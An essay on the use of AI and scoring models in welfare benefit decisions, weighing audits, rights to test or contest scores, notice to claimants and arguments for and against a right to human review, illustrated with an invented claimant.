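A language model could help people at the steps where many give up. It can put a refusal letter into plain words, point out the deadline and draft a reply. Fight Health Insurance, a free American website, already drafts appeals for patients. But a draft may misstate the law or a medical fact, and a reviewer who has read the same polished paragraphs many times may skim past the one sentence that matters. Ruth's bank statement would help her more than a well-written letter.

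British tribunals received 46,000 appeals about benefits and child support between April and June 2026, 55 per cent more than a year earlier. AI may have contributed, but *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* does not attribute the rise to it, and there are more ordinary explanations. In the quarter to April, the DWP completed 42 per cent more PIP reconsiderations than a year before, and claimants who lose one can appeal to the tribunal. It also granted PIP to 37 per cent of ordinary new claimants, down from 43 per cent, which gave more people a reason to appeal.

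The success rate at hearings stayed at 60 per cent, but most of the cases in that quarter probably began before the surge, so it is too early to tell whether the extra appeals are as strong as the old ones. The tribunal could learn more by asking on its form whether AI helped to write the appeal, then comparing the outcomes of appeals written with and without it. It would have to allow for any differences between claimants who use AI and those who don't.

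With 129,000 cases open, agencies and tribunals also have an obvious reason to use AI. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial of generative AI in benefits adjudication. They note that in 2017 injured American veterans waited an average of five to seven years for a disability appeal, and that an estimated 7 per cent died waiting. A tool that shortened such waits could do a lot of good.

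A trial of this kind needs to measure mistakes as well as speed. If software summarises the appeals, someone should check a sample of the summaries against the documents and count the omissions. Otherwise, a claimant might use one model to explain what another left out, and the model summarising the appeal might leave it out again.

### Finding mistakes without waiting for an appeal

An audit, such as the random check of 400 refusals, can reach people who never appeal. But it may produce only an average, and Stewart points out that an applicant can't use a finding about a whole group to show that the system got her own case wrong. The agency should therefore correct the individual mistakes its auditors find and look for others with the same cause.

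Suppose a reviewer discovers that the summary software missed Ruth's statement because she had uploaded it as a photograph. The agency could then check the file of every suspended claimant who had uploaded a photograph, without waiting for complaints. Checking similar cases this way would have made the biggest difference in Robodebt, where the department lost at the tribunal and kept using the same method. It works less well when a mistake depends on something only the claimant knows, such as why a relative paid money into her account.

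Another option is to suspend a system when too many appeals succeed. The threshold would be hard to set. A 50 per cent threshold would have caught every large Medicare Advantage insurer in KFF's 2024 analysis, since even Kaiser reversed 51 per cent. The rule would also give an agency a reason to reject good appeals or discourage people from making them. Basing the rule on random checks would avoid both problems. The agency could also switch off only part of the system, so that it no longer triggered refusals and suspensions but still sped up approvals.

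Stewart's proposal for evidentiary rights would let people test a system themselves. After an unfavourable decision, a person would have 30 days to request access and could try up to 50 changes to their details. In one invented example, a 58-year-old engineer scores 0.42 in a hiring system that requires 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71. She wouldn't win automatically, but the employer would have to justify the difference.

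This goes further than an explanation because the applicant chooses what to test, whereas an employer explaining the score might prefer to cite a qualification she lacks. Ruth would get less access, because for fraud detection Stewart would allow it only through licensed representatives or other intermediaries. A representative might find that her new bank account had raised her score above 80, but Ruth would still need a reviewer with the power to restore her payment.

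Stewart supports the proposal by comparing 168 legal disputes, in which people who obtained evidence about the system won far more often than those who did not. The data are weaker than that contrast suggests. The main results include 28 disputes without access to evidence, 11 of them finished, but the paper's list of cases contains 38 such disputes, 14 of them finished. Only one succeeded on either count. Stewart also describes three disputes, involving Redfin, Macy's and LinkedIn, as failures despite access in the text, but lists them as disputes without access.

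One researcher classified every case, counting borderline disputes as partial access if the people involved could make specific, testable claims about the system and as no access if their claims remained general. People with specific claims probably had stronger cases to begin with, so the measure of access partly reflects the strength of the case. The list also includes Amazon's decision to drop a hiring tool after an internal audit, which is weak evidence of what a rejected applicant could achieve by testing the tool.

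There is still a good argument for letting people test decisions, since someone who can't check a score can hardly dispute it. But Stewart expects the scheme to be affordable partly because few people would use it, and cites credit reports, which about 4 per cent of consumers dispute each year. If as few people used the scheme, most of those with a wrong score would never run a test, and the agency would still have to look for the errors itself.

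## Should people have a right to a human if the machine is more accurate?

If a machine makes fewer mistakes than officials do, there is less reason to have a person decide every claim. There is a stronger case for letting people appeal an unfavourable decision to a person. Even a good system makes some mistakes that only the claimant can point out, and many people think that whoever stops their payments owes them a hearing. Critics reply that human reviewers add mistakes of their own, and that confident, well-advised people benefit most from appeals.

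The leading critic is Aziz Huq, an American law professor. People are involved in every machine decision because they choose the model's training data, decide which facts it considers and adjust it until it works. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) argues that the right must therefore mean, more narrowly, that a person steps in after the machine has dealt with the individual case. He doubts that this would make decisions more accurate. He cites Berk, Sorenson and Barnes, who estimated that letting a model decide which domestic-violence defendants to release would cut the share who reoffended from 20 to 10 per cent.

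### Someone to answer for the decision

Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, defend a right to challenge automated decisions, modelled on the due process that American courts require of governments. They want this right in addition to rules for whole systems, such as audits. A law could set out exact steps or only a general standard, and it could guarantee only a fair process or also specify what people are entitled to get. The American rules on credit-card disputes set out exact steps and let a cardholder withhold the disputed amount while the bank investigates, whereas in Ruth's case the agency keeps the money during the dispute.

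Part of their argument is that letting people contest a decision shows them respect. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, describe two theories that support this idea. Under the first, which they trace to the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron among others, officials should consult a person about the facts and how the law applies to her, because she is not an object for them to dispose of. The second draws on research by Tom Tyler and Allan Lind, who found that people learn whether society values them from the way officials treat them. Under this theory, officials should listen attentively "even when there is no chance of influencing the outcome".

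Under either theory, Ruth should get a hearing even if reviewers almost never changed a decision, whereas someone who values review only for its accuracy would abolish it. But a hearing that could never change the decision is a strange way to show respect. If Ruth produced her bank statement and the official listened kindly but left the suspension in place, she might well feel worse than if nobody had listened.

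Huq also doubts that people are better than machines at treating claimants with dignity. An official may judge Ruth in a few minutes or dislike her, and she has to describe her problems to a powerful stranger. Some users of Woebot, a chatbot therapist, find it easier to talk to because they don't feel judged, and Huq suggests that welfare claimants might feel the same about an automated service. This is a good reason not to force people into interviews, but a weaker objection to an optional review, since claimants who would rather not see anyone don't have to ask for one.

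An official can also answer for a decision in ways that software can't, because a tribunal can question him and his employer can discipline him. But the head of the agency could accept responsibility for the model without opening Ruth's file, so this is as much an argument for naming a responsible person as for giving Ruth a hearing.

### The case that nobody foresaw

Suppose the two moves that raised Ruth's score were to escape a violent partner, and she opened the new bank account so that he couldn't see her money. The model gives the same score to everyone with the same recorded facts, so it can't distinguish her from someone who is hiding income.

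In *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, Binns (2022) argues that only human judgement can provide individual justice, which requires officials to assess each case on its own merits, without generalising from earlier cases. Participants in the experiments reported in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) raised similar concerns about generalisation and indignity.

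Huq would reply that if the model leaves out something important, the agency should add it, which helps everyone in the same position. This works for common problems. To account for domestic violence, though, the agency would have to ask every claimant about it, and the next unusual case would involve something else.

He also argues that unusual facts are irrelevant when the law is a fixed rule. If a benefit falls by 50 pence for each pound earned, it doesn't matter why someone earned the money. But many appeals are about whether the agency has the right facts. Ruth's bank statement is relevant under the agency's existing rules, and the software missed it.

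Human judgement may also be less tailored to the individual than its defenders hope. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) reports that simple decision trees, using only a few facts about each case, can accurately model judges' bail decisions. If Ruth's caseworker also considers only three or four facts, he gives her little individual justice. But a model could match a judge in 95 of 100 cases and still miss the five in which the judge noticed something odd, which are the cases for which people want a judge.

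Since Huq and Binns wrote, language models have become able to read a letter from Ruth explaining why she moved and take it into account, so it is harder to claim that only a person could notice her circumstances. The better argument for involving a person is that someone has to judge how much those circumstances should count. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations, which those who point to human flaws tend to overlook. Huq partly agrees, since he would not use machines for decisions with an ethical component. He and his opponents might therefore agree that a person should decide whether it is reasonable to buy a disabled child a communication device.

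### Predicting and blaming

Huq accepts another limit on statistical evidence and explains it with an example adapted from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop's screensaver is blue 90% of the time. Its owner, who is out, assumes that the screen is blue, while a friend walks past and sees that it is. If the screen was not in fact blue, the owner was just unlucky, but something must have gone wrong with the friend's eyesight. The friend's belief, unlike the owner's, depends on the screen's actual colour.

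Ruth's score of 83 is like the owner's guess, because she would have the same score whether or not the agency had overpaid her. The score may be good enough for deciding whose file to open, but an accusation of fraud needs evidence about what she did.

Huq thinks the distinction matters mainly for deterrence, because people have less reason to behave honestly if honesty doesn't affect whether they are blamed. He sees deterrence as the state's concern, and points out that governments mostly use machine learning for predictions. But an honest person accused of fraud based on a score would also have her own complaint, since nothing she did could have prevented the accusation. This supports a right to a decision based on evidence about her, whether a person or a machine examines it.

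### When reviewers add mistakes

Huq borrows the phrase "undue process" for safeguards that do more harm than good. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled that federal judges no longer had to follow the sentencing guidelines, which worked like a simple formula. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply and almost doubled in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. Huq also cites research finding that probation officers made a risk tool's predictions less accurate when they overrode it. Like much of Green's evidence, these examples come from criminal justice rather than benefits.

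An invented example shows when a review of benefit decisions would fail Huq's test. A model refuses 2,200 applicants, 200 of them wrongly. Of the wrongly refused, 100 appeal, as do 400 of the rightly refused. Reviewers correct 70 of the 100 mistakes.

| | Careful reviewers | Easily persuaded reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly refused people still without money | 130 | 130 |
| People paid who should not be | 20 | 80 |
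| Total mistakes (200 without review) | 150 | 210 |

The easily persuaded reviewers add more mistakes than they correct. But this count treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. If leaving someone without money is twice as bad as paying someone who isn't entitled to it, even these reviewers reduce the harm, from 400 points to 340. Huq objects that money paid to the wrong person could have gone to someone in need. That is true when the number of homes is fixed or a benefit's budget is capped, but less so when a benefit goes to everyone who qualifies.

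Reviews also cost money. Metikoš and van Domselaar describe Richard Posner, an American judge and economist of law, as holding that legal procedures should minimise the combined cost of mistakes and of preventing them. If each of the 500 reviews costs £60, the agency spends £30,000 to correct 70 wrongful refusals, or about £430 each. By Posner's test, careful reviewers are probably worth paying for if a wrongful refusal typically costs someone a month's rent, but may not be if it delays a £20 payment.

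Delay is harder to justify, because it also affects people with strong cases. A team that closes ten appeals a day needs 50 working days to clear 500, so someone with an obvious mistake in her file could wait ten weeks. The agency could shorten such waits by first reviewing appeals that include a new document.

### Who gets the human?

Huq expects wealth, knowledge and social class to be better predictors of who appeals than the merits of the case. Levesque (2024) uses the term "analog privilege" for exceptions that give elites human attention while automated systems deal with everyone else. In online content moderation, for example, a select few get human review. Binns also warns that applying human judgement unevenly creates its own injustice.

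Suppose the summary software misses bank statements from both Ruth and a neighbour, but only the neighbour has an adviser who writes to the agency. Abolishing reviews would treat the two women equally only by leaving both without money. It would be better if the neighbour's successful challenge also helped Ruth. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* calls for group rights to contest AI systems, which might let a claimants' organisation challenge the software for everyone whose statements it missed. The organisation would still need money and expertise, but Ruth would not have to find her own adviser.

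### A right to a better machine

Huq instead proposes a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision". At a minimum, the system must not rely on flawed training data and must meet the industry's usual performance standards. Adam-Prassl (2026) likewise concludes in *The Right to a Human Decision* that the right to a human has failed at everything people expect of it, from accuracy to dignity, and wants the law to protect human agency by additional or different means.

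Huq acknowledges that the hardest case for him is Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who failed an automated background check for federal housing assistance. The check had flagged her by mistake, and this was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it. Huq replies that any system makes some mistakes, so the legal question should be whether the system was flawed, not whether it was wrong about her. He would rely on audits and testing to improve it for everybody.

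Audits would find some faults that individuals can't. But if a database links an applicant to somebody else's record, an auditor who looks only at the database may see nothing wrong. *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) argues that individual challenges help governments discover errors that affect many people. So even an agency that cares only about accuracy has a reason to listen to the applicant.

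Huq's right would also be hard to use without notice. To argue in court that a model is badly calibrated, Ruth would have to know that it exists and get evidence about its performance. Few claimants could pay an expert to analyse that evidence, so most would depend on a regulator or a charity to bring the case.

### Will anybody read the notice?

Long experience with online privacy suggests that notices can become a formality. Huq cites research that found people valued their privacy differently when asked how much they would accept to give it up than when asked how much they would pay to protect it. They also accept small immediate rewards for a permanent loss of privacy. A line about AI on a benefit form might have as little effect as a privacy notice.

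Metikoš and van Domselaar discuss two further criticisms. The "transparency fallacy" is the belief that people can use technical information to find a system's faults, when most people and most of their lawyers lack the skills to do so. "Procedural fetishism" means valuing a procedure for its own sake, which lets an agency defend a bad system by pointing to the letters it sends.

These criticisms are stronger against general notices than against a notice sent with a suspension. Ruth has a strong reason to read a letter that explains why her money has stopped. She doesn't need to understand the model if the letter tells her that software helped select her claim and that the agency has no bank statement for March. According to *Challenging the Machine*, due process already requires American agencies to tailor the opportunity to challenge a decision to the abilities and circumstances of the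 people affected.

A notice can be useful even if not everyone reads it. If an agency sends 20,000 letters and 1 per cent of recipients take theirs to an adviser, advisers will see 200 letters and may spot that the same document keeps going missing. The agency could also send two versions of the letter and count how many people supply the missing document after each. If neither version makes a difference, the notice is a formality and the agency should rewrite it.

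### Would notice help people cheat?

An agency can disclose that it uses a model without disclosing the model's thresholds, just as drivers know that the police use speed cameras but not the exact speed that triggers each one. On Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law website, Keller and Drake draw a related distinction between making a system visible, explaining its technical workings and letting people contest its decisions. They accept that requiring such measures would slow the introduction of AI into public services.

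| What the agency discloses | How it helps Ruth | How it helps a cheat |
|---|---|---|
| A model selected the claim | She can ask about the score | Very little once the payment has stopped |
| The review is about savings | She can send the right statement | He can prepare a false story |
| A new bank account raised the score | She can explain the account | He can keep using his old one |
| The threshold is 80, and each fact adds a set number of points | She can check the total | He can adjust his claim until it scores 79 |

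The fraud objection is strong against the last row and weak against the first. For the rows in between, its strength depends largely on how easily a cheat can change the fact in question. Someone can move a payment to another account, for example, but can't change their age. Some changes would be welcome. If reporting a new address late raised people's scores, publishing this might encourage them to report promptly. *The Right to Game AI-Systems* goes further and explores, as a speculative exercise, a right to game these systems as a way of contesting them.

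Even the first row carries some risk if the agency also notifies people whom it flagged and then cleared. A cheat who gets one of these notices learns that his claim was flagged and that his story worked. The agency could send the notices several months later, and check some claims at random so that nobody can be sure of avoiding a check. It could also show its thresholds in confidence to a regulator or tribunal, so that outsiders could still find an unfair rule.

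### Is popularity a reason for a right?

Huq suggests that the demand for human review may be little more than an aesthetic preference. Following such a preference can do harm. In 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, gave in to pressure from residents and stopped using a highly effective model to find defective water pipes. The human choices that replaced it had a far lower success rate, so some households presumably kept bad pipes for longer.

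Preferences may also change. In The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, the law professor Cary Coglianese defends Huq and points to eBay's automated tool for settling disputes. Customers who use it are apparently more likely to return than customers who never have a dispute. He expects that many people would choose an automated government service over a human one that is perfunctory or takes years. But eBay customers can shop elsewhere, and their disputes rarely affect whether they can pay the rent.

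Shany (2023) finds that campaigners and lawmakers have justified new human rights with moral claims, an analysis of the problem and broad political support. Popularity has therefore been one reason among others for recognising a right. The surveys show broad support for a right to a human, and people slightly prefer officials even when machines perform equally well. But few respondents had to consider what they would have to give up for human review.

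Public support for human appeals is a better argument for funding reviewers than for a right that courts must enforce at any cost. Metikoš and van Domselaar note that even the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who believed that a wrong verdict does a person a moral injury, left it to democratic decision how much to spend on preventing such injuries. Voters may reasonably decide to pay for people to hear appeals, just as they pay for parks. But most voters are not claimants, and a majority that valued speed or savings could vote to remove the reviewers. Ruth's claim to a hearing is more secure if it rests on the harm a wrongful suspension would do to her.

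### The first decision or the appeal?

Huq's objections are most convincing against having a person make every first decision. If the machine is more accurate, using people for these decisions would add mistakes and delay to thousands of cases in which nobody has complained. Far fewer people appeal, and they often bring new evidence. Having a person make the first decision is easier to justify where the harm would be hard to undo, as when a suspension could lead to an eviction, or where people are unlikely to appeal.

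But agencies can automate appeals too. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada for software to draft rulings on unemployment benefits from hearing transcripts and documents. A human referee would check and sign each ruling, with the aim of cutting the work from three hours to five minutes. If the referee disagreed with the draft, the department would investigate the discrepancy. That would give a busy referee a reason to agree, on top of any automation bias. As agencies automate more of the first decision, claimants depend more on an appeal in which somebody reads the evidence.

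An agency could use an accurate machine to make time for that reading. Suppose software could safely clear 45 of the caseworker's 60 files each day but could not suspend anyone. It might, for example, match people's bank statements to what they had declared. He would then have half an hour for each of the other 15 files, long enough to ring Ruth and ask for the statement before her money stopped.
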